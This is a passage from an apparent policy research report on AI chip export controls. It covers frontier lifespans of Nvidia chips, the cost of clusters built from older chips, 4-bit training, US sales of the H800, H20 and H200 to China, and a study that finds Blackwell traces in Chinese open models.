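Tacit knowledge fits five of the six cases in which it has a clear effect, willingness to overpay fits six of eight, and the speed of the frontier fits worst, at three of eight. These counts are only a rough guide. Pakistan's lag runs to its first enriched uranium, while most of the others measure replication, and a different cut-off would change some of the entries in the matrix. Many entries are also debatable. For example, MacKenzie and Spinardi treat the Soviet bomb as evidence for tacit knowledge because the copy took longer than the original. In the matrix it counts against that explanation, because four years is short for a team that had only documents.

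Ten cases are too few to estimate how many years each of the seven causes adds. Even if each cause were either present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations. The causes tend to occur together, since a government that will pay almost anything can train engineers and buy foreign tools. Successful programmes are also more likely to appear in the record.

The cases can still disprove some simple generalizations. Pakistan shows that a country does not need a strong industrial base to enrich uranium quickly, and China's engines show that money and a foreign supplier are not always enough. But these cases can't establish an average lag for older technology, or how long the next rival will take with a different technology.

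### Does denial speed up domestic substitutes?

Refusing to sell a product protects a rival country's producers from foreign competition. It may also deprive them of the components and advice they need to improve. Export controls are therefore most likely to encourage local substitutes where engineers can already make the product, or can buy its main inputs elsewhere.

Juhász's study of the Napoleonic blockade is the best historical evidence that protection can help. France already had mechanics who could build spinning machines. C-DAC's engineers in India could buy processors on the open market. Alcatel already knew how to build satellites when it replaced the American parts in them.

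Observers sometimes give denial too much credit, as some did with TaihuLight, which was well under way before the United States refused Intel a licence. Continued access can slow domestic work, as it may have done with Russian engines, but that doesn't mean cutting off access would have produced a good engine sooner.

*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) tries to isolate the effect of recent US restrictions using patent applications. It uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in restricted fields with the change in other fields over the same period and treats the difference as the effect of the restrictions. The study estimates that American applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent relative to unaffected fields. It found no significant decline in applications in China by Chinese applicants.

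Chinese companies also filed fewer patents abroad. The paper suggests that losing access to the American market may have given them less reason to innovate, which is the opposite of what we would expect if denial mainly spurred them on. The method assumes that restricted and unrestricted fields would otherwise have changed in parallel, which is doubtful because Washington restricted the fields it considered most important. Patent applications also depend on where companies hope to sell. An American company that can no longer sell a chip in China has less reason to patent it there, whether or not Chinese engineers have learned to make a replacement.

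In *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Matteo Crosignani and colleagues followed American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. These suppliers were more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not target. Their share prices fell relative to what market movements would predict, a loss of about $130 billion in value. This lost business gave Chinese competitors an opening, but the study's estimates of American losses don't show how good the Chinese replacements were.

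*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) links Chinese patents to the scientific papers behind them and finds that Chinese inventors' reliance on Chinese research rose sharply and broadly between 2000 and 2025. The result also holds for high-impact journals and for China's largest companies and leading universities. The paper concludes that restricting exports of scientific knowledge is becoming less effective. That may be right, but the paper measures a trend rather than the effect of controls, and China was investing heavily in research anyway. Published science is also the knowledge that spreads most easily, and a factory can have all the relevant papers and still produce mostly faulty chips.

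## How long does an AI chip stay useful for frontier training?

For a country that can buy older AI chips, replication lags matter less than how fast the chips lose their value for training models near the frontier. One guide to this is a chip's frontier lifespan, the age at which leading laboratories stop training their largest models on it. Chips released since 2017 have usually had a frontier lifespan of about four years.

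### Frontier lifespans since 2017

Epoch AI calculated chips' frontier lifespans by matching its database of AI models with its database of chips. It counted a model as frontier if its training compute was among the ten largest when the developer published it. Five designs at least as new as Nvidia's 2017 V100 had dropped out of frontier use. Their median lifespan was 3.9 years, and they ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years. Seven earlier designs had a median of 2.6 years and ranged from 0.6 to 3.7 years.

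The newer group is the better guide, because AI training became an industry around the time of the V100. Before then, developers used many different chips and trained an average of only 2.1 frontier models on each design, compared with 9.3 since.

Epoch AI counted a chip as retired from frontier training once seven months had passed without a new frontier model trained on it. It chose seven months because 95 per cent of the gaps between successive frontier models trained on the same chip design were no longer than that. A chip can be counted as retired too early under this rule. If each gap has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding seven months, a design with nine frontier models, and therefore eight gaps, has about a one-in-three chance of at least one gap that long.

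The rule left out two designs that were still in use. Because the newer group has only five chips, adding those two could change the median substantially. The new median will be between 3.9 and 4.5 years if both last longer than 3.9 years, and between 2.3 and 3.9 years if both last less than that. Epoch AI also could not determine which chips had trained nine of the frontier models. Finally, chips stopped doing frontier work slightly earlier than the figures suggest, because developers often publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it.

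Chips stay in use for smaller models after developers stop using them for frontier training. In Epoch AI's wider list of notable models, one chip design was still used to train new models 6.5 years after its release. The median for chips on that list is only 2.1 years, but mainly because the list includes chips that few developers ever used.

### Which chips trained the models of 2026?

Nvidia's H100 went on sale in September 2022. A lifespan of 3.9 years would have ended in August 2026, and one of 4.5 years, the longest in Epoch AI's sample, would end in March 2027. In December 2025, IFP found that most of the recent frontier models had been trained on Hopper chips such as the H100, and it knew of no published model trained on the newer Blackwell chips.

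That changed within weeks, at least at OpenAI. Nvidia says OpenAI trained and ran GPT-5.2, released that December, on a mix of Hopper and Blackwell systems, but doesn't say which it used for training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, entirely on Blackwell. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. Nvidia's chief executive said OpenAI used more than 100,000 Blackwell chips to train it, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026).

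If GPT-5.2 was the last frontier model trained on the H100, the chip's useful life for frontier training was about three and a quarter years, shorter than the median but well within the range. But OpenAI gets new chips earlier than most developers, so others may have trained large models on Hopper later in 2026. Google and Anthropic train largely on other designs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, so their models don't help date the move away from Hopper.

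OpenAI's switch also doesn't mean that Hopper chips had become too weak for a model like Astra. By IFP's figures, a GB200 Blackwell chip does 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and an H100 does 1,979 trillion, so matching 100,000 GB200s would take about 253,000 H100s. The AI company xAI had slightly more computing power than that at its Colossus site in June 2025, with 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 GB200s, equal to about 276,000 H100s.

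### Speed per chip and speed per dollar

Nvidia's best chips have improved very quickly. Del Sozzo and colleagues took the top data-centre chip of each year from 2007 to 2025 and found that 16-bit performance grew by 68.7 per cent a year. To see what this does to an older chip, multiply the yearly growth over its lifespan:

improvement after t years = (1 + yearly growth)^t

At 68.7 per cent growth a year, a new chip is about 7.7 times as fast (1.687^3.9) as the 3.9-year-old chip a laboratory is about to retire. But it also costs more. Across all of Nvidia's data-centre chips, performance per dollar grew by only 40.8 per cent a year, which multiplies it by about 3.8 over the same period (1.408^3.9).

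| Measure | Yearly growth | Increase over 3.9 years |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance, top chips | 68.7% | 7.7 times |
| 16-bit performance per watt, top chips | 55.4% | 5.6 times |
| 16-bit performance per dollar, all data-centre chips | 40.8% | 3.8 times |
| Memory bandwidth, top chips | 29.6% | 2.7 times |
| Launch price, top chips | 22.7% | 2.2 times |
| Power use, top chips | 8.6% | 1.4 times |

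The per-dollar figure covers a wider group of chips, but this makes little difference. For the top chips alone, dividing the growth in speed by the growth in price shows that speed per dollar grew 37.5 per cent a year, or about 3.5 times over 3.9 years.

These are averages over 18 years, but much of the gain came around 2016 and 2017, when Nvidia first built in 16-bit arithmetic and then added units designed for the matrix multiplications that dominate AI. They also use launch prices, so a buyer who gets a four-year-old chip at a discount pays less than 3.8 times as much for the same performance.

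A laboratory can make up for slower chips by buying more of them, so the cost of the whole cluster is a better guide to an older chip's usefulness than the chip's generation or speed. The factor of 7.7 would matter most in a device that relies on a single chip, such as a phone or a missile.

### What an equal cluster of older chips costs

IFP compared the H200 with the B300, Nvidia's best Blackwell chip. At 8-bit precision, a training cluster of H200s delivered about 70 per cent as much performance per dollar as one of B300s, so an H200 cluster of equal speed would cost roughly 50 per cent more.

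Readers can reproduce most of the calculation from IFP's inputs. A server with eight B300s does 36 petaflops at 8 bits and one with eight H200s does 16, so a laboratory needs 2.25 H200 servers to match one B300 server. Nvidia does not publish purchase prices, so IFP used cloud rents as a stand-in, at $41.24 an hour for the B300 server and $22.58 for the H200 server. In a B300 cluster, servers account for 71 per cent of the cost, networking for 19 and energy for 10. IFP assumed networking costs rise with the number of chips.

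Setting the cost of the B300 cluster at 100, the H200 cluster costs

71 × (2.25 × 22.58 ÷ 41.24) + 19 × 2.25 + 10 × (2.25 × 10.2 ÷ 15.1) ≈ 145

where 10.2 and 15.1 are the servers' maximum power use in kilowatts. The table extends this to two older chips. It uses 16-bit speeds, because the older chips cannot do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. IFP's speed for the A100 seems to count skipped zeros, so the table halves it.

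| Chip | Servers needed | Server cost | Networking | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 (2025) | 1 | 71 | 19 | 10 | 100 |
| H200 (2024) | 2.25 | 87 | 43 | 15 | 145 |
| A100 (2020) | 7.2 | 136 | 137 | 31 | 304 |
| V100 (2017) | 18 | 117 | 342 | 42 | 500 |

Even the V100, which needs no licence for China, costs only five times as much for the same theoretical speed. Most of that cost is networking, and the estimate may be too high because slower chips can work with slower, cheaper connections. But nobody could buy enough V100s to match a large modern cluster, and the calculation assumes that 18 times as many servers would work together just as efficiently.

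IFP's case against large H200 sales is stronger if the chip looks competitive. The result depends heavily on relative rents, which have since changed, but not by enough to overturn it. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정 2026), a Korean news report, gives hourly rents per chip on 7 September 2026 of $3.28 for the H100, $4.56 for the H200 and $6.75 for the B200, a Blackwell chip as fast as the B300 at 8 bits. By the same method, matching a B200 cluster at these rents would have cost about 67 per cent more with H200s, up from 61 per cent at IFP's rents, and about 36 per cent more with H100s, which have the same processor as H200s.

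### Does 4-bit training work?

The H200 compares much less favourably with the B300 if laboratories can train with 4-bit numbers. Storing each number in fewer bits speeds up arithmetic and saves memory, but makes the numbers less exact. The B300 server does 108 petaflops at 4 bits, three times its 8-bit speed, while Hopper chips such as the H200 can't do 4-bit arithmetic. IFP estimates that an H200 cluster would then deliver 20 per cent of the B300 cluster's performance per dollar, so matching the B300 cluster's performance would cost about five times as much.

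At the average growth in performance per dollar, a 45 per cent cost penalty equals about thirteen months of progress, and a fivefold penalty equals nearly five years. The H200 is therefore about one year or nearly five years out of date for training, depending largely on 4-bit arithmetic.

Four bits allow only 16 different codes. NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, gives each small block of numbers its own scale factor so that these codes can cover the range the block needs. Rounding is still crude; for example, the format has no value between 2 and 3. If the chip always rounded 2.4 down to 2, the errors could build up over a long training run. Engineers can instead have it round 2.4 to 3 with a probability of 40 per cent and to 2 otherwise, which keeps the average at 2.4.

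When IFP wrote in December 2025, no flagship model was known to have used 4-bit training. By June 2026 Nvidia had used it for a large model of its own. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) calls this the largest demonstration to date of stable and accurate training in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. At three points in training, Nvidia's engineers copied the model, switched the copy to 16 bits and continued training it for 74 billion tokens (fragments of text). On average, the 4-bit model's prediction error was less than 0.4 per cent higher than the copies'. The difference is small, but the test does not show how well a model trained in 16 bits from the beginning would have done.

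Other results give more reason for caution. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). When they used 4 bits in every layer of the smaller model, training with their best method broke down after about 300 billion tokens. Keeping the last 15 per cent of the network in 16 bits prevented this, and left the final error within 1.2 per cent of 16-bit training for the smaller model and 0.81 per cent for the larger one. They also found that weaker methods often looked better at first, so 4-bit training needs long, expensive tests. They write that there is "still no definitive solution", even though most of them work at Nvidia, which would benefit from the format's success.

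The gain in speed can also be much smaller than the chip's specifications suggest. The developers of a small model described in *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) trained about 20 per cent faster with NVFP4 than with 16 bits, and switched back to 16 bits for roughly the last quarter of training. On paper, a B300 is six times as fast at 4 bits as at 16. But only some of the work can use 4-bit arithmetic. If a fifth of the running time becomes six times as fast and the rest stays the same, the overall gain is

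1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 6) = 1.2

or 20 per cent. Large models spend more of their time on the matrix multiplications that benefit, so a frontier laboratory would probably gain more. Even so, if 4-bit training made a B300 cluster 20 per cent faster than 8-bit training does, an equal H200 cluster would cost about 74 per cent more, which is far from five times as much.

By late 2026, 4-bit training had moved from small trials to at least one large model. This doesn't show that OpenAI, xAI or Meta, which have the right chips, had used it for their flagship models. IFP cites an Epoch AI finding that earlier number formats took three to four years to become widespread. Blackwell added hardware support for NVFP4 in 2024, so if it follows the same pattern, most developers would adopt it in 2027 or 2028.

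### Power, connections and memory

Electricity makes up only about a tenth of the cost of a training cluster, so an inefficient chip adds little to the bill. Inefficiency matters more when a site cannot get more power. Per kilowatt, an H200 server does about two-thirds as much 8-bit arithmetic as a B300 server, so a data centre with a fixed grid connection could raise its computing power by about half by replacing H200 servers with B300 servers. A laboratory short of power would therefore retire its older chips sooner than it would on cost alone.

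Older buildings, by contrast, can keep older chips in use for longer. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, the cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts for A100s that run into 2029, and power constraints and legacy infrastructure help keep such chips profitable. A building without enough power or cooling for a rack of Blackwells may still suit the chips already in it.

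Chips in a cluster also have to exchange results, as the processors in older supercomputers did. Nvidia's fastest connection, NVLink, joins 72 chips in a Blackwell rack but only eight in a standard H200 server. Nvidia's claim that Blackwell is 30 times as fast as the H200 relies partly on this difference. The claim is about inference (running a finished model) and assumes a large model that has to answer very quickly. IFP divides the 30 by 2 for the number format, 3.5 for the connections and 2.5 for the price, which leaves an advantage of about 1.7 times. The factor of 3.5 assumes that a buyer could connect H200s in larger groups, an option Nvidia once advertised but no longer seems to offer. IFP argues that most training doesn't need such large groups anyway.

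Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than computing speed, so older chips fall behind more slowly in work that depends on bandwidth. The H200 server moves 38.4 terabytes a second and the B300 server moves 64. At IFP's rental prices, the H200 provides slightly more bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth matters mostly for inference, which is now part of training too. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from their scores, and generating them takes a lot of memory bandwidth.

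However, comparing chips by bandwidth alone probably overstates how useful older ones are. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The estimate accounts for memory and the connections between chips, and it suggests that newer systems have improved more for this kind of work than their arithmetic speed indicates.

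### Yearly releases and scarce chips

Nvidia used to release a new generation of chips every two or three years and now does so about once a year. IFP expects this to shorten how long leading chips are used for frontier training. A lifespan of 3.9 years covered about one and a half generations at the old pace. If laboratories retire chips after a fixed number of new generations, that lifespan would shrink to about a year and a half at the new pace.

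But laboratories have more reason to retire a chip when it becomes too expensive to use than when Nvidia releases a new generation. More frequent releases don't make an old chip obsolete any faster unless yearly progress also speeds up. The H200 comparison shows little sign of that at 8 bits. A chip released about a year later made an equal cluster about 31 per cent cheaper, which is close to the long-run average. If 4-bit training succeeds, progress will have been much faster.

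The growth in laboratories' computing power is a stronger reason to expect shorter lifespans. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, so its 2023 total would be only 6 per cent of the later one. An old cluster can therefore become too small to train a frontier model while its chips are still good value. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that new flagship chips account for most of Nvidia's installed computing power within three years.

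A shortage of chips, however, makes older ones more valuable. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40 per cent rise in H100 rents in spring 2026, and TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) describes a smaller rise in China. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, rents since January had risen by 160 per cent for the H200, 120 per cent for the B200 and 35 per cent for the H100. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. These figures come from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies and used data from Ornn, which sells chip price data.

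In the same market, H200 rents rose by a larger percentage than B200 rents after January 2026, so the older chip became more expensive relative to the newer one. The investor Tomasz Tunguz inferred that new models were making older chips less valuable, because the extra cost of renting a B200 instead of an H200 rose from $0.28 an hour in November 2025 to $1.80 by spring 2026. But a gap in dollars can widen simply because all prices are rising.

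Old chips can rent for high prices even if no one is training frontier models on them. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* attributes part of old chips' continuing value to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on rented hardware. A chip can earn money this way for years after it was last used to train a frontier model.

An older chip can also help produce frontier models without being used to train them. Most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. If a laboratory moves its experiments to older chips, it frees newer ones for the final run. Epoch AI's measure of frontier lifespan leaves out this use because it counts only the chips that do the training itself.

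## What did China do with the older AI chips it was allowed to buy?

From 2022 to 2026, Nvidia legally sold Chinese companies a series of AI chips that it had deliberately weakened or that were no longer its best. The Chinese company DeepSeek used one of these chip types to train a model close to the leading American ones within about two years. The contribution lag is harder to measure in other cases because few developers disclose which chips they used to train which model. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* audits the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's site, the main one for sharing open-weight models. It could link only one notable laboratory, Zhipu AI, to training on Huawei's Ascend chips.

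### The H800 and DeepSeek-V3

Nvidia complied with the October 2022 rule by slowing the A800's and H800's connections to other chips, but it did not slow their AI arithmetic. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the H800 is also slower than the H100 at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but rarely for AI. Until the October 2023 rule restricted both chips, Chinese companies could therefore buy a chip that did AI arithmetic as fast as the H100.

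DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few specialised parts of the network, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. The main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took about 54 days, or 2.664 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments.

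A common rule of thumb gives the training compute:

6 × active parameters × tokens = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 3 per cent of the 10²⁶-operation threshold in the US rule of January 2025. It also means each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations a second, or 17 per cent of its 8-bit peak.

The slow connection does most harm when engineers split each layer of a model across several chips, because the chips must then exchange results at every layer. DeepSeek's engineers saved enough memory to avoid this. They also arranged the work so that chips could send data for one batch while computing another, which eliminated nearly all the waiting. They did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, which, according to DeepSeek, no one had shown to work on such a large model. The US rule had relied on connection speed to limit what Chinese clusters could do, and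 better software made up for much of the difference.

DeepSeek's V3 was near the frontier but not at it. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which OpenAI and Anthropic had first released in May and June 2024. It was slightly worse than Claude at software engineering and worse than both at factual questions in English. OpenAI had also begun to release models that reason at length before they answer. V3 was not a model of this kind, though it beat an early one on one mathematics test.

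Nvidia announced the H800 in March 2023. If DeepSeek bought its H800s between then and the October ban, the contribution lag was 14 to 21 months. The lag would be shorter if DeepSeek bought some of the chips later from stock already in China, or if one of its earlier models counts as near the frontier.

DeepSeek's success with the H800 is less relevant to selling old chips than it first appears, because the H800 belonged to Nvidia's newest generation when it went on sale. The case shows how quickly a capable laboratory can use a slightly weakened new chip.

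### The H20 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large

After the 2023 rule, the H20 was the best chip Nvidia could legally sell to China. In November 2024, the Chinese internet company Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, a large open-weight model. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues that Tencent trained a state-of-the-art model on H20s by using efficient software, and presents this as evidence that hardware controls are futile.

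The only evidence that Tencent used H20s is a statement in the documentation it published with the model. Gupta and colleagues also examined the training code for signs of which chips were used. The code uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia's chips, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia's chips have supported only since 2020, and a way of linking chips that Nvidia limits to its data-centre products. This rules out AMD chips and gaming cards, but the code is consistent with an H20, an A100 or an H100. Tencent had openly used A100s for another model that year, and it had an obvious reason to name a legal chip.

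If the statement is true, the contribution lag was at most 13 months, counting from the October 2023 rule that led Nvidia to design the H20. It was probably less than a year, since Chinese customers seem to have received the chip in quantity only in 2024. However, Gupta and colleagues compare Hunyuan-Large only with other open models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, so Hunyuan-Large was less clearly near the frontier than DeepSeek-V3 was.

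Gupta and colleagues also write that the H20 offers three-quarters of the H100's performance. That is far too high for arithmetic speed, since figures from Del Sozzo and colleagues imply that the H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's total processing performance (TPP). The H20 does have more memory than the usual H100, 96 gigabytes against 80, which helps engineers fit a large model onto fewer chips.

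A buyer can make up for slow chips by using more of them or running them longer. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had the same peak output as about 13,700 H20s. The main training run for V3 took 54 days on the H800s, and would have taken about a year on 2,048 H20s running at the same fraction of their peak. The H20s would probably have run closer to their peak, because slower chips spend less of their time waiting for data.

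### The best chip China could buy

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the TPP of the best exportable chip with that of the B300, Nvidia's best chip in 2025. They found a gap of 23.6 times under the rules of January 2025 and 3.54 times once the H200 became exportable. Measured against the B300, the gap under the 2022 rule is also 3.54 times, because the H800 and H200 do AI arithmetic equally fast.

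The figure for the 2022 rule is hypothetical, because that rule was no longer in force when the B300 appeared. Comparing each export chip with the best Nvidia chip of its own time separates the effect of the rules from that of technical progress:

| Time | Best Nvidia chip for China | Best Nvidia chip elsewhere | Gap in TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | H800 | H100 | None |
| After the October 2023 rule | H20 | H100 | 6.7 times |
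| 2025 | H20 | B300 | 23.6 times |
| After the H200 decision | H200 | B300 | 3.54 times |

The 2023 rule opened a 6.7-fold gap, and Nvidia's progress widened it by a further factor of 3.54 over the next two years. A fixed threshold therefore becomes stricter every year. The H200 also fell further behind during 2026, because Nvidia's Rubin chip does nearly nine times as many 8-bit operations a second.

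Chinese buyers were not as far behind in value for money. The B300 had 5.16 times the TPP per dollar of the H20 and 2.57 times that of the H200. These ratios use the B300's 4-bit speed. At 8 bits, it is only about 2.25 times as fast as the H200.

### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The BIS rule, issued on 13 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips, such as AMD's MI325X. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the main conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter had to certify that the sale would not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers needed.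 It also had to identify the chips' users, including remote users.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but each chip for China first had to go to an independent laboratory in the United States for testing. This let the US government charge a 25 per cent import tariff on the chips. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but not on imports that a company later sends abroad.

Tang and Tran doubt that officials could enforce the conditions on users. Buyers can move chips after delivery or hide behind shell companies, and American officials have little power to check inside China.

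The volume cap was not very restrictive. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the cap would allow 787,000 to a million H200s. A million would have given Chinese laboratories about four times as much computing power as China could make itself that year. Tang and Tran say "more than twice", but they compare numbers of chips rather than computing power. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by January, at a reported $27,000 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock.

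The condition on American supply could have mattered more. IFP found little public evidence that selling existing H200s would take chips from American customers, but judged that making new ones almost certainly would, because Nvidia's newer chips need the same scarce memory and factory capacity. It estimated that every 100,000 new H200s could delay about 75,000 Blackwell B200s, which together have 1.7 times the processing power of those H200s. Nvidia had made about 250,000 more H200s by early March. IFP has argued against large H200 sales, but Nvidia does face this trade-off. That month it reportedly stopped making H200s and moved the capacity to Rubin chips while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. It then said it would start making H200s again.

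### Strategic obsolescence

The administration defended the sales with an argument known as strategic obsolescence. The United States would sell China older but still useful chips and keep the best ones for itself. According to Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the White House adviser David Sacks argued that sales would bring in money for Nvidia and the government and keep Chinese developers building their systems around American technology, especially CUDA, the software programmers use to run Nvidia's chips.

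The argument depends partly on how obsolete the H200 is. American demand for new H200s had nearly disappeared. According to IFP, recorded sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Tang and Tran write that American data centres were even decommissioning H200s. But cloud companies could rent out all the H200s they had, and the usual rent rose from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00 during 2025. American companies evidently preferred to buy newer chips but still had plenty of use for the H200. At launch prices, buying the same 8-bit computing speed costs about 63 per cent more with H200s than with B300s.

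Quantity matters more than the age of the chip. IFP had estimated that unrestricted H200 sales would cut the American advantage in new AI computing power in 2026 from at least 21 times to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and how far developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic. The volume cap ruled out the most extreme of these outcomes, but a million H200s would still have greatly increased China's supply.

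Tang and Tran also doubt that the sales would create lasting dependence. They expect China to use the H200 as a stopgap while its own production grows, since the offer did not seem to weaken Beijing's push for domestic chips.

### The Chinese debate over buying

Chinese commentators understood the American reasoning but disagreed about how to respond. Those who favoured buying the chips argued that China had enough engineers and uses for AI but too little computing power, so its companies trained models slowly and could not serve enough users. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, both wanted H200s.

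Much of the commentary in state and financial media was more sceptical. Wang and Delach found four main objections:

- The United States could cut off supply again, as it had in April 2025 when it halted sales of the H20 without warning.
- Imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers just when they needed large orders and feedback from users.
- Foreign chips might contain hidden means of tracking them or shutting them down. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over this in July 2025, and Nvidia denied it.
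- Developers who built their software on CUDA would find it expensive to switch to Chinese chips later.

In its last objection, Beijing agrees with the American claim about dependence and treats it as a reason not to buy. If both governments are right about CUDA, the policy could succeed only if Chinese companies bought H200s against Beijing's wishes.

The Chinese government compromised. In early 2026 it authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 H200s between them, but it also reportedly warned companies not to buy foreign chips unless they had to, and in some cases made them buy a minimum number of domestic chips as well. The US State Department also slowed sales. By early February, it was holding up licences while it pressed for tighter conditions.

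### 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

By November 2026, Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but far fewer chips had reached them than either government had authorised. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several major internet companies had each received about 10,000 in the preceding months. For most of the year, then, Beijing restricted the supply of H200s more than Washington did.

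On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Financial Express points out that the $2.4 billion may include Hopper chips other than the H200. If it was all for H200s at $27,000 each, Nvidia sold about 89,000 of them. That is roughly consistent with several companies receiving 10,000 each, but the chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at the same price. Nvidia may have recorded those sales in other quarters or not yet recorded them.

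Nvidia may have halted sales because 600,000 chips were already waiting and it could sell newer ones elsewhere. Licensed Hopper products sold to China made up only about 2 per cent of its $115.8 billion revenue that quarter. Political changes may also have contributed. Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia was setting up a board committee on national security and export controls.

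No developer is known to have trained a near-frontier model on licensed H200s by then, so the chip's contribution lag cannot be measured yet. Most buyers had owned theirs for only a few months. At DeepSeek's efficiency, one company's 10,000 H200s could repeat the main training run for V3 in about 11 days, but they would be only about 4 per cent of the number needed to match the Blackwell cluster that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-6 Astra. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would be more than twice the number needed.

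### Traces of newer chips

Some of the best Chinese models of 2026 may not have depended on older chips. On 12 November, the research group Unemployment Labs, led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published a study of the weights of Chinese open models. Mahadik reports in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that six models released since April by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group carry traces of Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not export to China without a licence. Earlier models from the same companies match Hopper, the previous generation of Nvidia chips.

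Researchers can test which kind of chip generated the random numbers that developers assign to a model before training. These numbers depend partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and some of the original pattern survives training. The results matched the disclosed hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. The method also indicates that DeepSeek-V3 was trained on Hopper chips, but it can't confirm that DeepSeek used H800s, because the H100 and H200 leave the same trace.

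The traces show which chips created a model's starting weights, but a developer could in principle have then trained the model on other chips. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* quotes the researchers as saying that their evidence "supports, without proving" that Blackwell chips were also used for training. The researchers are not confident in their estimates of how many chips each developer used, and their method cannot show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* notes that Chinese companies could apparently rent Blackwell chips abroad legally.

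DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but he has not named them. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, no outside group had yet repeated all the tests on real chips.

American officials had already made similar claims without publishing technical evidence. In February, Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) quoted a senior official as saying that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips. In July, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining Blackwell servers and using more of them in Thailand, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. The study makes it more likely that both companies used Blackwell chips, but it provides no evidence of how they got them.

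Recent Chinese successes are therefore poor evidence of what older chips can do. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures put Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, within one generation of the American frontier. But it is also one of the six models with Blackwell traces, so crediting it to the H800 or H20 would probably be wrong.

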